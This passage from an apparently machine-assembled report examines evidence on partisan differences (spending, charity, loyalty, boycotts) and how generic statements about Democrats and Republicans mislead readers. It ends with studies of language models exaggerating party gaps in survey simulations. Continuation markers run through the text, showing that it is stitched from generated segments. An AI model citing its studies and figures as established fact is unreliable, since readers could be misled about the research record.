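The surveys rarely recorded party, so Wang and colleagues guessed it from age, education, region and similar details. Where they could check, the guesses were right only about 57% of the time. Such errors make the parties look more alike than they are, so they could have hidden a modest difference in spending. They would also have blurred the large differences in beliefs about unemployment, but those still appeared. For one question about buying household goods, the researchers also had people's own reports of their party, and they found no lasting gap there either.

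Kamdar and Ray (2023) disagree. In *Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption*, they argue from survey and consumption data that party plays a central role in what households buy. *The Political Economy of Home Buying* presents evidence that people whose party holds power tend to buy homes sooner, and get lower returns as a result. Buying a house is a bet on the next decade or more, so general feelings about the economy may affect that decision more than the decision to buy a car. Even if these researchers are right, their findings show that each party's supporters spend more freely when their own side is in power, not that Democrats are big spenders.

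### Charitable giving

In *Who Really Cares* (2006), the economist Arthur Brooks argued that conservatives give more to charity than liberals. He attributed this to liberals' character, saying they wanted the government to help the poor with other people's taxes and so felt less need to give. If he was right, people who support public spending would tend to be less generous with their own money.

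Michele Margolis and Michael Sances first found no statistical difference in giving between liberals and conservatives with similar characteristics, in a draft quoted by the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2012). They traced Brooks's result to an unusual survey question, which asked people to describe their outlook "politically and socially". The people who called themselves conservative were poorer than the liberals, unlike in other surveys. But their published article, *Partisan Differences in Nonpartisan Activity* (2016), used three national surveys and found that Republicans and conservatives gave more than Democrats and liberals, by up to $160 a year depending on the survey and the measure of politics.

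But Margolis and Sances did not find support for Brooks's explanation. Differences in religiosity, rather than opinions about government spending, accounted for the gap. Republicans go to church more often, and churches ask their members for money, often in front of other members.

Whether conservatives or liberals give more depends on the kind of charity. Berry, Glaser and Schildkraut (2026), in *Rethinking Who Really Cares*, asked 1,000 Americans about religious and secular giving separately. Conservatives gave an average of $1,926 a year to religious organisations, compared with $1,015 for liberals. Liberals gave an average of $669 to secular organisations, compared with $438 for conservatives. Liberals were also more likely to give something. Adding the averages would not reliably show which group gives more overall, because the liberals' religious figure seems to cover only those who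 gave to religious organisations, a smaller group.

Once Berry and colleagues adjusted for age, income and church attendance, ideology no longer predicted whether someone gave at all. Whether to make such adjustments depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which party's supporters give more should not adjust for religion, because churchgoing is part of what Republicans are like, but has to adjust for it when asking whether conservative politics makes people generous. Writers on both sides can therefore pick the result that suits them and still describe it accurately.

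Yang and Liu's meta-analysis, *Are conservatives more charitable than liberals in the U.S.?* (2021), combined 421 estimates from 31 studies. Conservatives were more charitable overall, but the results varied with the type of giving, how researchers measured it and whether they adjusted for religiosity. In the five studies in *Helping a Few a Lot or Many a Little*, liberals and conservatives gave similar amounts, but liberals spread the money over more charities and conservatives gave more to each. A writer could use this result to describe liberals as wider in their sympathies or conservatives as more committed.

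### Voting for the party and following its leader

In the 2024 exit poll by Edison Research, 95% of Democrats voted for Kamala Harris and 94% of Republicans voted for Donald Trump, so the parties were about equally loyal by this measure. The measure overstates loyalty in both parties because pollsters ask about party and vote at the same time. A lifelong Democrat who has just voted for Trump may well identify as an independent.

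Following the same voters over time avoids that problem. Pew's study of the 2024 election, which checked turnout against official records, found that 85% of people who voted for Trump in 2020 voted for him again, while 79% of Joe Biden's 2020 voters backed Harris. Most of the rest in both groups did not vote. Trump's voters may look more loyal partly because he ran both times, whereas Biden's voters had a new candidate in 2024.

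A vote for a party can also be a vote against the other one. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 81% of Democrats thought of their vote in that year's congressional elections as a vote against Trump. Some of the most reliable Democrats are not very fond of their party. Kiley and colleagues describe a young, very progressive group who almost always back Democrats over Republicans. Only 61% of them view the Democratic Party favourably, and 33% think it cares a great deal or quite a bit about people like them.

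Republicans are divided about their leader too. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 68% of Republicans approved of Trump's job performance in April 2026, down from 73% in January. In the oldest and most moderate of the right-leaning groups that Kiley and colleagues describe, 54% of those who voted in 2024 chose Trump, but by 2026 only 36% of the group approved of him. A writer can make Republicans look devoted by citing the 94% who voted for him, or disillusioned by citing the approval figures.

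In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested whether partisans would follow their party's leader even when he took the other side's position. Trump had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, such as the minimum wage, so the researchers could truthfully tell some people that he supported the liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative one. Republicans who heard that Trump took the liberal position became more likely to support it. People who called themselves conservative were among those most likely to follow him, which suggests that some of them use the word more for a group they belong to than for a set of policies.

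The experiment used a Republican leader, so it could not show whether Democrats would do the same. A 2003 experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gives some reason to think they would. He showed liberal and conservative students a generous or a strict welfare policy, and both groups tended to support the policy they believed their own party had endorsed, regardless of its content. There is therefore good experimental evidence that many Republicans follow their leader, but neither experiment made the comparison needed to show that they do so more than Democrats.

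### What the loyalty questionnaire adds

In 2009, the psychologists Graham, Haidt and Nosek, who developed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, published their main comparison of liberals and conservatives. They used several methods, including asking people how much money they would want for acts such as burning their country's flag in private or leaving the club or team they valued most. Conservatives generally gave more weight to loyalty than liberals did. Many of the participants had volunteered through a website, so they were probably more interested in politics and morality than most Americans.

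Two of the six loyalty items on the standard questionnaire concern love of country and pride in its history. Gallup has found that pride in being American changes with the party in power. In 2024, 62% of Democrats were extremely or very proud to be American, but only 36% were a year later, after Trump had returned to office. Among Republicans in 2025, the figure was 92%. Pride in being American isn't the same as pride in the country's history, but if the two rise and fall together, some of the gap in loyalty scores will depend on who is president.

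In 2016 Don Davis and colleagues found that loyalty and the other "binding" foundations were less strongly connected with conservatism among black Americans than among white Americans. Black voters mostly support Democrats, so researchers can't assume that a gap between mostly white liberals and conservatives is the same between Democrats and Republicans.

Critics have also questioned whether moral foundations cause ideology or the reverse. Kevin Smith and colleagues (2017) and Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2019) surveyed the same people more than once and found that moral foundation scores were not very stable. Hatemi's team also found that people's ideology predicted their later scores better than their scores predicted their later ideology. Some people may therefore rate loyalty highly because they are conservative. The statement "conservatives score higher on loyalty" can still be accurate,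 but these findings are a reason not to present loyalty as a deep trait that leads people to the Republican Party.

### How much two groups can overlap

Researchers usually report a gap like this in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the scores within a group are. The loyalty gap varies from sample to sample, so this example uses a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, with Republicans averaging higher than Democrats and scores in both groups following a bell curve with the same spread.

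Now pick one Republican and one Democrat at random and subtract the Democrat's score from the Republican's. On average the result is 0.4. It varies more than a single score does, because both people vary, and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The chance that the Republican scores higher is the chance that the result is above zero:

P(Republican scores higher) = Φ(0.4 / √2) = Φ(0.28) ≈ 0.61

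Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. So the Republican outscores the Democrat about 61% of the time. Knowing the two people's parties raises the chance of correctly guessing who scored higher from 50% to about 61%.

A small gap in averages can look large among extreme cases. With the same figures, about 2.3% of Democrats and 5.5% of Republicans score at least two standard deviations above the Democratic average. If the parties are the same size, a journalist looking for people unusually devoted to their group will find more than two Republicans for every Democrat.

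The gap over the size of government is much wider. If 79% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans want a bigger government, and we pair a Democrat with a Republican at random, only the Democrat will want it in about 60% of pairs. Only the Republican will want it in about 5%, and the two will agree in the remaining 35%. "Democrats want more public services" is therefore a far better guide to individuals than "Republicans value loyalty".

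### Brands and boycotts

In *Ideology and Brand Consumption* (2013), Romana Khan, Kanishka Misra and Vishal Singh compared supermarket sales across US counties. In counties that voted more Republican and were more religious, established national brands had a larger share of sales relative to generics, and new products sold less well. The researchers connected this with a preference for tradition and a dislike of uncertainty.

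County sales figures don't show who bought what. Republican counties contain many Democrats, and the pattern could come from how shops there stock their shelves. Buying established brands is also different from being loyal to one of them. The national brands' share includes households that switch every week between two famous detergents and leaves out those that have bought the same generic for ten years. So it is accurate to say that Republican areas buy more established brands, but the figures don't show that Republicans are loyal customers.

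Recent boycotts suggest that politics can override buying habits. In April 2023, many conservatives stopped buying Bud Light, then the best-selling beer in the United States, after the brand worked with a transgender influencer. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that sales over the next three months were about 28% lower than in the same period of earlier years, with larger drops in more Republican counties.

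Democrats have done something similar. In 2025 Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated that Tesla would have sold 67% to 83% more cars in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025 if its chief executive, Elon Musk, had not become a partisan figure. The company was vulnerable because many of its customers were Democrats.

Calls for a boycott don't always have a lasting effect. When the head of the food company Goya praised Trump in 2020, opponents called for a boycott and supporters urged people to buy Goya products. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu found that sales rose by 22%, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. Shoppers can also react to the seller's politics instead of the brand's. Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, describes an experiment in which people were less likely to buy discounted Amazon gift cards from someone whose politics they disagreed with. The cards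 were worth the same whoever sold them, so people who refused them because of the seller's politics gave up a discount.

### The main claims compared

| Claim | Best evidence | Size | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats are more likely to want a bigger government with more services | Pew Research Center, April 2025 | 79% of Democrats, 24% of Republicans | Many Republicans want more spending on the border and the military |
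| Republicans worry more about the deficit | Pew Research Center, 2018–2026 | 36 points more in May 2024, 4 points less in April 2026 | Depends on who is president |
| Partisans spend more after their side wins the presidency | Mian and colleagues | Close to zero | Home buying may be an exception |
| Republicans give more to charity | Margolis and Sances | Up to $160 a year | Religiosity explains the gap, and liberals give more to secular causes |
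| Republicans vote more loyally than Democrats | Edison exit poll, 2024 | 94% of Republicans, 95% of Democrats | People who desert a party may stop naming it as theirs |
| Conservatives score higher on loyalty | Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009 | Varies between samples | Depends on which groups the items mention |
| Republicans follow their leader on policy | Barber and Pope, 2019 | Support moved towards Trump's stated position | No matching test of Democrats |
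| Republican areas buy more established brands | Khan, Misra and Singh, 2013 | A consistent pattern across many products | Describes counties, not individual shoppers |

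## How readers take general statements about parties

An accurate statement about Democrats or Republicans can still leave a reader with a false belief. Readers interpret it based on what they already think about the parties, fill in what it leaves out, and may later remember a simpler version. Researchers have studied each of these steps, mostly through online surveys of American adults.

### What people already believe

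For *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) asked 1,000 Americans in March 2015 to guess what share of each party's supporters belonged to groups that people associate with that party. They compared the guesses with figures from large 2012 surveys.

| Group | Average guess | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 31.7% | 6.3% |
| Democrats who belong to a labour union | 39.3% | 10.5% |
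| Democrats who are black | 41.9% | 23.9% |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 a year | 38.2% | 2.2% |
| Republicans aged 65 or older | 39.1% | 21.3% |
| Republicans who are evangelical Christians | 41.6% | 34.3% |

People were less accurate about the opposing party, but they were wrong about their own too. Republicans guessed that 38% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, and Democrats guessed 29%. For nearly every group, people who followed politics most closely made the largest errors.

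Ahler and Sood ran another experiment to check whether the guesses were sincere. Some participants, on a survey that paid 25 cents, could earn an extra five cents for each answer within five points of the truth. They did no better than the others, so people probably weren't exaggerating just to express dislike. Other participants had to give percentages that added up to 100, which reduced the average error of 23 points by only about two. A third set of participants saw each group's share of the US population before guessing about the parties, and did slightly worse.

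Other researchers doubt that the guesses show much about parties. In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. They found that people who are unsure of a percentage shift their guesses towards a middling figure, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. People make the same errors when estimating how many Americans own a washing machine. In YouGov polls, Americans guessed that 30% of all US adults were gay or lesbian, but the true figure was 3%. A guess of 32% for Democrats may therefore not reflect a special belief about Democrats.

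As a simplified example, suppose 10% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans have a trait, and someone estimates both figures roughly correctly but reports the midpoint between each estimate and 50%. The answers will be about 30% and 27%. Both are far too high, but the gap between the parties has shrunk from six points to three. In *Measuring Misperceptions* (2021), Lilla Orr and Gregory Huber compared people's guesses about the two parties directly and found that people underestimated many of the demographic differences, which fits this pattern. Bordalo and colleagues' stereotype theory predicts that people will instead exaggerate such gaps.

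The rescaling explanation is probably incomplete as well. In experiments reported in Kardosh and Sklar's *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (2026), 45% of the faces people saw were black, but the average estimate was above 50%. People could not have reached that estimate by moving their answers towards a typical figure for a minority, which would be below 50%. Kardosh and Sklar think that people also notice and remember members of minorities more readily. Matthew Graham's *Measuring misperceptions* (not Orr and Huber's similarly titled paper) adds that a wrong survey answer doesn't by itself show that someone holds a false belief, because the person may be guessing and give a different answer next time.

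The dispute is mainly about demographic guesses. For opinions, the clearest error is that people think each party is more uniform than it is. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024), in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes*, ran five studies with 9,405 people. Participants placed 20 tokens for Democrats and 20 for Republicans along an 11-point scale of opinion on abortion, border control or gun control. In the most representative sample, they placed the average member of each party about right, but showed less than half the real spread of opinion within each party, even their own.

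The format of the question also affected people's estimates. In another of the studies, people who gave a single number for each party placed the parties about six points apart on average, compared with about five points for people who used tokens. The real gaps were between 3.0 and 3.7 points. Participants also tended to place the most extreme tokens first, which suggests that extreme partisans come to mind most easily. Someone reading a chatbot's answer is unlikely to picture 20 different Republicans, so a sentence about "Republicans" may bring the extreme ones to mind.

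### Why people accept generics so easily

A bare plural such as "Republicans value loyalty" does little to correct this picture. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that generics like this one express the mind's default way of generalizing, which doesn't involve counting. People accept "ducks lay eggs", although only mature females do, because laying eggs is how ducks characteristically reproduce. They also accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although very few mosquitoes do. Leslie says people need little evidence here because the trait is dangerous, and they assume that other mosquitoes can carry the virus too.

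Leslie worries about the effects of thinking about social groups in the same way. After supporters of one party commit a few violent acts, some people may accept "Democrats are violent" or "Republicans are violent". This helps explain political insults but explains "Republicans value loyalty" less well, because valuing loyalty is neither dangerous nor especially striking.

Generics about ordinary traits can also mislead readers. In 2010 the psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman gave adults facts about invented animals. People often accepted a generic about a species when told that far fewer than all its members had the trait. But people who read only the generic tended to guess that nearly all the animals had it. Readers can therefore take a generic to mean much more than the evidence that led someone to accept it.

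Haslanger objected to "women are submissive" because it invites hearers to infer something about women's nature. If nobody objects to that suggestion, the conversation continues as if everyone had agreed. Objecting is also awkward because the speaker can point to accurate statistics. Haslanger therefore recommends challenging the suggestion instead of denying the figures. An experiment by Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and Christina Tworek gives her some support. Adults and four-year-olds read a picture book about invented people called Zarpies. Those who read generics about Zarpies were more likely to think that Zarpies shared a deep nature than those who read about one Zarpie at a time. The effect may be weaker for parties, because people can leave them.

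In *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul doubts that generics deserve so much of the blame. Other general statements can suggest the same thing. "Most Republicans are like that" is hardly safer if the listener takes it as a remark about Republicans' nature. Some generics, such as "black Americans face discrimination", also help people describe injustice. Saul's argument weakens the case for banning generics, but it doesn't show that all wordings have the same effect, which experiments would have to test.

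### Three studies of generics about parties

In *Generically partisan*, Novoa and colleagues tested this kind of sentence on real American parties. In their first study, 417 participants judged generics such as "Democrats favor affirmative action" and estimated how common the positions were in each party. Participants thought the parties were much further apart than they were. They also accepted a generic as long as they believed the position was more common in the named party than in the other, even when they thought well under half of the named party held it.

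In the second study, 928 participants received generic and non-generic statements from political leaders and later tried to recall them. They tended to recall the statements as generic, whatever the original form. The third study gave 422 people new political information. Generic statements increased how polarized they thought the parties were, and more than non-generic statements did.

Together, the results suggest how a true comparison can lead to a false belief even if nobody lies or dislikes either party. Suppose that 40% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats support a new tariff. A speaker who notices the difference says "Republicans support the tariff", which is acceptable by the standard participants used in the first study. A listener takes this to mean that most Republicans support it, when 60% do not, and may also conclude that Democrats are firmly against it. The listener then repeats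 the sentence to someone else.

More careful wording may only delay the problem. If the speaker had said "Republicans are twice as likely as Democrats to support the tariff", the listener might still have remembered "Republicans support the tariff" a week later. The full sequence from acceptance to memory to judgment is an inference, because Novoa and colleagues tested these in separate studies and did not follow one sentence through all three.

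*Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a study of antidemocratic attitudes in the United States, reports that Republicans were 5.2 percentage points more likely than Democrats to support putting loyalty to their party above the Constitution in a contested election. Majorities of both parties opposed it. By the standard in the first experiment, many people would probably accept the sentence "Republicans put their party before the Constitution", although it is false of most Republicans. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of two other violations of democratic norms, so a writer could easily write an equally misleading sentence about them.

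Generics are less likely to mislead readers when a trait is common in one party and rare in the other. "Democrats want a bigger government", for example, is true both as a comparison with Republicans and as a claim about most Democrats.

### Three ways to word the loyalty finding

The loyalty finding is a harder case because the typical gap in scores is fairly small and no natural cut-off separates people who value loyalty from people who don't. A chatbot could word it in at least three ways. The last row of the table uses the earlier illustrative gap of 0.4 standard deviations.

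| Wording | What the reader has to guess | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Republicans value loyalty" | How many do, and whether Democrats do too | Generics made people's judgments of the parties more polarized than non-generic statements did |
| "On average, Republicans score higher than Democrats on loyalty questionnaires" | How large the gap is | People tend to remember non-generic statements as generics |
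| "Republicans score higher on average, but a randomly chosen Republican outscores a randomly chosen Democrat only about 61% of the time" | Why the groups differ, and what the questionnaire measures | Information about overlap helped readers in studies of other groups |

The evidence is strongest against the generic statement. The comparison of averages is better because it doesn't imply that Democrats lack loyalty. But it doesn't give the size of the gap, and readers who already exaggerate party differences may well imagine a large one.

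The version with overlap would probably leave readers with the most accurate belief. It tells them how much members of a party differ from one another, which is the information Dias and colleagues found people were missing. In 2019 the psychologists Paul Hanel, Gregory Maio and Antony Manstead tested different ways of presenting differences between social groups. Readers who received information about similarities judged the groups more accurately, and felt more positively about an outgroup, than readers who saw an ordinary bar chart of the averages. Bar charts that showed only part of the scale led readers to greatly overestimate the differences.

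Nobody seems to have tested the three loyalty sentences against each other, though, and some readers might take the overlap version to mean that 61% of Republicans are loyal. There are also other accurate ways to describe the same gap, such as saying that the two groups' bell curves share about 84% of their area. "An 84% overlap" makes the parties sound almost identical, while "61% of the time" makes the difference sound more noticeable. A writer who always used the first phrase for unflattering findings about Democrats and the second for those about Republicans would be favoring Democrats, even if every sentence were accurate.

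The topic may matter as well. Busby and colleagues found a link between trait-based stereotypes and polarization, which is another reason for care with a sentence about loyalty, though the link doesn't show that reading one such sentence makes anyone more polarized.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Although accurate figures can mislead, they can also improve how people see the opposing party. Ahler and Sood tested this in two experiments with 1,036 and 821 participants. Some people learned the true share of four groups in the opposing party, such as the share of Republicans who earn over $250,000. In the first experiment, participants then placed a typical supporter of that party on policy scales with extreme end points. One end of the tax scale, for example, was a 100% tax on all income above a national maximum. Partisans who had learned the figures chose the extreme end 29% of the time,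 compared with 35% for those who had not seen or discussed them. Those who had learned the figures also rated the opposing party 6.4 points more warmly on a scale from 0 to 100.

The second experiment asked how people would feel about events such as a family member marrying someone from the other party. The effect was smaller, about 2.5 points out of 100. Participants did learn the facts, since their average error fell from 27.7 points to 6.1 by the end of the survey. Asking people to guess the shares without correcting them also seemed to help a little. Ahler and Sood suggest that writing down a number makes people notice that their picture of a party is implausible. But participants answered everything in a single sitting, so the experiments don't show how long these effects lasted.

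Other studies have corrected different beliefs. *American partisans misperceive the diversity, not the extremity, of other partisans' attitudes*, by Lelkes and colleagues, reports that showing people how varied opinion is within the parties reduced hostility and made the opposing party seem less threatening. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes three studies in which You and Lee corrected people's exaggerated beliefs about how much their own side dislikes the other. The corrections lowered hostility and support for political violence. In research led by Joseph Mernyk, a correction about the other side's support for violence still had an effect about a month later.

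Correcting people's beliefs about the other party does not always reduce polarization. According to *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024), Sean Westwood and colleagues found no reduction when they corrected beliefs about the other party's support for violence and undemocratic practices. Individual participants' answers about the other party also varied greatly over time. If someone has no settled belief about how many Republicans support violence, a correction has little to change.

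The broadest evidence suggests that effects on feelings are small and short-lived. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combines results for 77 treatments from 25 published studies, including many that did not correct facts. On average, the treatments reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks. The researchers also tested combined and repeated treatments, but neither was a reliable solution. Keskintürk (2025), in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, calls the paper an overdue correction to research on polarization.

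These results measure whether people like the other party more, not whether they know more about it. Someone may learn that only 2% of Republicans earn over $250,000, remember it for years and still dislike Republicans as much as before. A chatbot that aims to inform people would still have succeeded in that case. Researchers have much less evidence about how long the more accurate beliefs last, and the memory results in *Generically partisan* give reason to doubt that readers will remember the details.

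### What a long conversation might change

Most of these experiments gave people a few sentences or figures and then tested them. A conversation with a chatbot can contain dozens of statements about partisans, and their effects might add up or cancel out. A chatbot might give exact percentages in its first answer, then write "since Republicans value loyalty" in its fifth. The experiments don't show which the user would remember.

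Users also choose what to ask, whereas researchers usually decide which statement each participant sees. Someone who asks why Republicans are so loyal may already have a strong opinion and pick out the parts of the answer that fit it. But a user can ask "do you mean most Republicans?", which a participant reading a fixed sentence cannot. Users might also trust a chatbot more than the political leaders whose statements the memory study used, because people may expect leaders to exaggerate.

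There is some evidence that conversations can have longer-lasting effects than short treatments. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. But that chatbot answered each person's own reasons for one particular belief. A passing generalization about Democrats is a much weaker attempt to persuade, and users may not notice it.

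Real dialogue between people is the most effective treatment for partisan hostility but is hard to provide on a large scale, according to Olson (2025) in *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*. Chatbots can talk to millions of people, but talking to one may not have the same effect as talking to a neighbour from the other party.

Simulated readers can't settle the matter yet either. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, gave language models long invented life stories and asked them to answer surveys as Democrats or Republicans. The answers matched those of real partisans up to 87% more closely than answers from earlier methods. That makes such simulations useful for planning research, but matching existing surveys doesn't show how a person would respond to a new conversation.

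A more direct test would randomly assign people to have several conversations with a chatbot that presents the same findings as generics, as averages or as percentages with overlap. A few weeks later, researchers could ask them to estimate what share of each party has the traits. Asking only whether the answers seemed fair would not be enough, because a reader can think an answer was fair and still remember it wrongly.

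## Controlled tests of how models describe partisans

A chatbot's description of Democrats or Republicans may be inaccurate, and readers can form false beliefs even from an accurate one. Researchers test the accuracy of these descriptions by asking a language model survey questions and comparing its answers with those of real partisans. Some ask the model where a party stands, while others tell it to answer as a particular Democrat or Republican. With both methods, models usually get the direction of a policy difference right but overstate its size.

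### Ten election questions and a moral questionnaire

Jeoung and colleagues used the more direct method. They asked six models, 20 times each, where the two parties stood on ten questions from the American National Election Studies, which covered subjects such as government services, health insurance, defence spending and abortion. The models, all now out of date, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, two versions of Meta's Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

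On the services question, 1 means many more services and much more spending, and 7 means many fewer services and much less spending. The average answers were:

| Who answered | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents, about themselves | 4.69 | 3.14 | 1.55 |
| Survey respondents, about the parties | 4.86 | 2.92 | 1.94 |
| GPT-3.5, about the parties | 6.85 | 2.15 | 4.70 |

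People overstated the gap by a quarter, while GPT-3.5 tripled it. GPT-3.5 put Republicans almost at the end of the scale, although the average Republican was less than a point from the middle.

To compare all ten questions, Jeoung and colleagues used gamma, the number in Bordalo and colleagues' stereotype equation that is zero when a belief is accurate and rises with exaggeration. It averaged 0.44 for people, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The other three models fell between 0.59 and 0.86. Suppose the true averages on a seven-point scale are 5 for Republicans and 3 for Democrats. A gamma of 0.89 then gives a stated Republican average of:

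1.89 × 5 − 0.89 × 3 = 6.78

People's average gamma of 0.44 gives an answer of 5.88. A gamma of 1.66 gives 8.32, which is off the scale, so an average gamma can't apply to every question. This is because gamma divides the error by the true gap and becomes very large when the parties barely differ. On the role of women in business and government, the real gap was only 0.27 points and people's gamma was 3.26, which accounts for most of their average. On a typical question, the models exaggerated far more than people did. The median gamma across the ten questions was about 0.12 for people, 0.73 for GPT-4 and 1.35 for GPT-3.5.

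These gammas also apply only to where the models put Republicans. In a separate check on the election questions, GPT-4 put Republicans about half a point too far right and Democrats about 1.4 points too far left. A chatbot with those errors would make both parties look more extreme than they are, especially Democrats.

The models' largest errors fit the stereotype theory. On defence spending, the most common Republican answer was 4, the midpoint, but the answer that best distinguished Republicans from Democrats was 6. One model put Republicans two points too high. On the general scale from liberal to conservative, 6 was both the most common Republican answer and the most distinctive, and no model put Republicans more than 0.9 points too high.

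Some of the apparent exaggeration may reflect a real difference, as in Bordalo and colleagues' election data, because respondents placed themselves while the models placed the party, which includes its politicians. This can't explain why the models gave more extreme placements than people did, since people also placed the parties. Timing might explain some of that gap, because the survey file covers several decades and respondents judged the parties of their own day, whereas a model given no date may describe the more divided parties of recent years. A better test would ask about "people who vote Republican" in a named year.

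For the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the researchers compared the models with 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats. GPT-4's gamma for loyalty was 2.14, the highest of its five foundations. The published figures imply that real Republicans averaged about 3.9 out of 6 on loyalty and real Democrats about 3.4, while GPT-4 gave Republicans about 4.9. GPT-4 also overstated Democrats' loyalty scores, so part of its error was unrelated to party. GPT-3.5 exaggerated Republicans' loyalty scores only slightly, and the smaller Llama model put them below the true average. The models therefore exaggerated loyalty less consistently than they exaggerated policy views.

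### Prompts that reduced the stereotyping

Jeoung and colleagues also tried three changes to the prompt. In one, they explained how people overestimate traits that distinguish a group. In another, they asked the model to give reasons for its answer. In the last, they showed the model its first answer along with the explanation and asked for a revision.

The effect was measured with a different number, kappa, which is high when a model often gives an answer for one party that it rarely gives for the other, and few of the first party's real supporters choose that answer. On the election questions, GPT-4's kappa fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, depending on the prompt, compared with 18 for real respondents. On the moral questionnaire, asking GPT-4 to revise its answer worked best, cutting kappa from 157 to 18. The prompts didn't help every model. Explaining the error raised the smaller Llama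 model's kappa on the election questions from 11 to 17.

A fall in kappa does not necessarily mean that a model's answers became more accurate. GPT-4 often gave the same answer all 20 times, and a model that does this can have a high kappa even if its answer matches the party's true average. Some of the fall may therefore be due to answers becoming more varied without becoming more accurate.

### Whether newer models still exaggerate

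Most of the recent evidence comes from simulated survey respondents, which companies and researchers use as a cheap substitute for people. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents, then had the models answer the same survey questions. In the table, a value of 1 means the simulated public matched the real one.

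| Model | Survey | Gap between parties | Spread within parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Five policy areas | 2.23 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.8 | Five policy areas | 1.84 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 4 | Five policy areas | 1.76 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.8 | Federal spending | 1.55 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 4 | Federal spending | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.8 | General Social Survey, 2024 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 | General Social Survey, 2024 | 1.56 | 0.63 |

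All three models overstated how far apart the parties are and how similar their members are. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which Bang and colleagues tested in October 2026, was the most capable of the three and made the largest errors. Party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in its answers as in people's. Its simulated respondents also held unusually consistent views across unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care.

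Some of the excess may come from the age of the surveys. The questions on five policy areas come from a study published in 2018, and those on federal spending from one published in 2017. If the parties have moved apart since then, a model that describes today's partisans will seem to exaggerate. Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 did come closest to real people on the 2024 survey, but they still overstated the gap by 39% and 56%. Bang and colleagues ran GPT-6.1-Sol on only one survey, at a low reasoning setting. A different setting might produce better answers.

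*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found the same kind of error in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models. Political outlook explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers. The models typically made gaps between groups two to four times too large, and the larger models did no better than the smallest. On the American questions, none of the models predicted individual answers better than a simple table of what people with the same characteristics usually say.

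Errors can also be larger for one party. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports how well three models predicted people's views on vaccine safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by an average of 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats, and GPT-5.4-mini by 0.86 and 0.61. Claude's predictions were also the most tilted towards scepticism about vaccines, so it probably overstated how sceptical Republicans are. Differences between groups were smaller on another question, so this doesn't show that models are generally less accurate about Republicans. But a model that exaggerates one party's unpopular views more than the other's treats the parties unequally, even if it always gets the direction right.

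Simulated friendships give less consistent results. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) had five older models play 100 real survey respondents and choose friends from among them. Three models gave Democrats and Republicans more friends from their own party, and fewer from the other, than the respondents reported. The other two gave nearly everyone, including Republicans, too few Republican friends. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey asked about "friends or family" and people don't choose their relatives.

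Kang and colleagues suggest one reason for such errors. A model given only a label such as "Republican" may give the exaggerated answers that outsiders imagine a Republican would give. The researchers gave models long life stories instead of labels. They also used models without the later training that makes chatbots helpful and polite, because that training tends to make a model's answers more uniform.

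Bang and colleagues tried other remedies, including telling models that real people often hold mixed views, giving them shorter life stories, and making their word choices more random. The simulated public became less rigid, but mainly because each simulated person answered more erratically. With Qwen3.8, simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people when they answered the same question twice. The researchers had more success when they gave each simulated person fixed values, a fixed level of interest in politics and, for the less interested, particular issues on which to disagree with their party. They also adjusted the answers to match real survey totals for each party, so the method still required accurate figures about the parties.

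Bang and colleagues cite research by Meister and others, who found that models describe the range of opinion in a group better than they simulate it. A chatbot playing a Democrat may therefore make larger errors than one telling a user what Democrats think. Repeating Jeoung and colleagues' test on current models would measure the difference.

### When a difference belongs in the answer

Models can also make the opposite mistake by denying a difference that exists. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness tests have encouraged this. Of the 37 earlier tests they reviewed, 32 defined fairness as treating groups identically.

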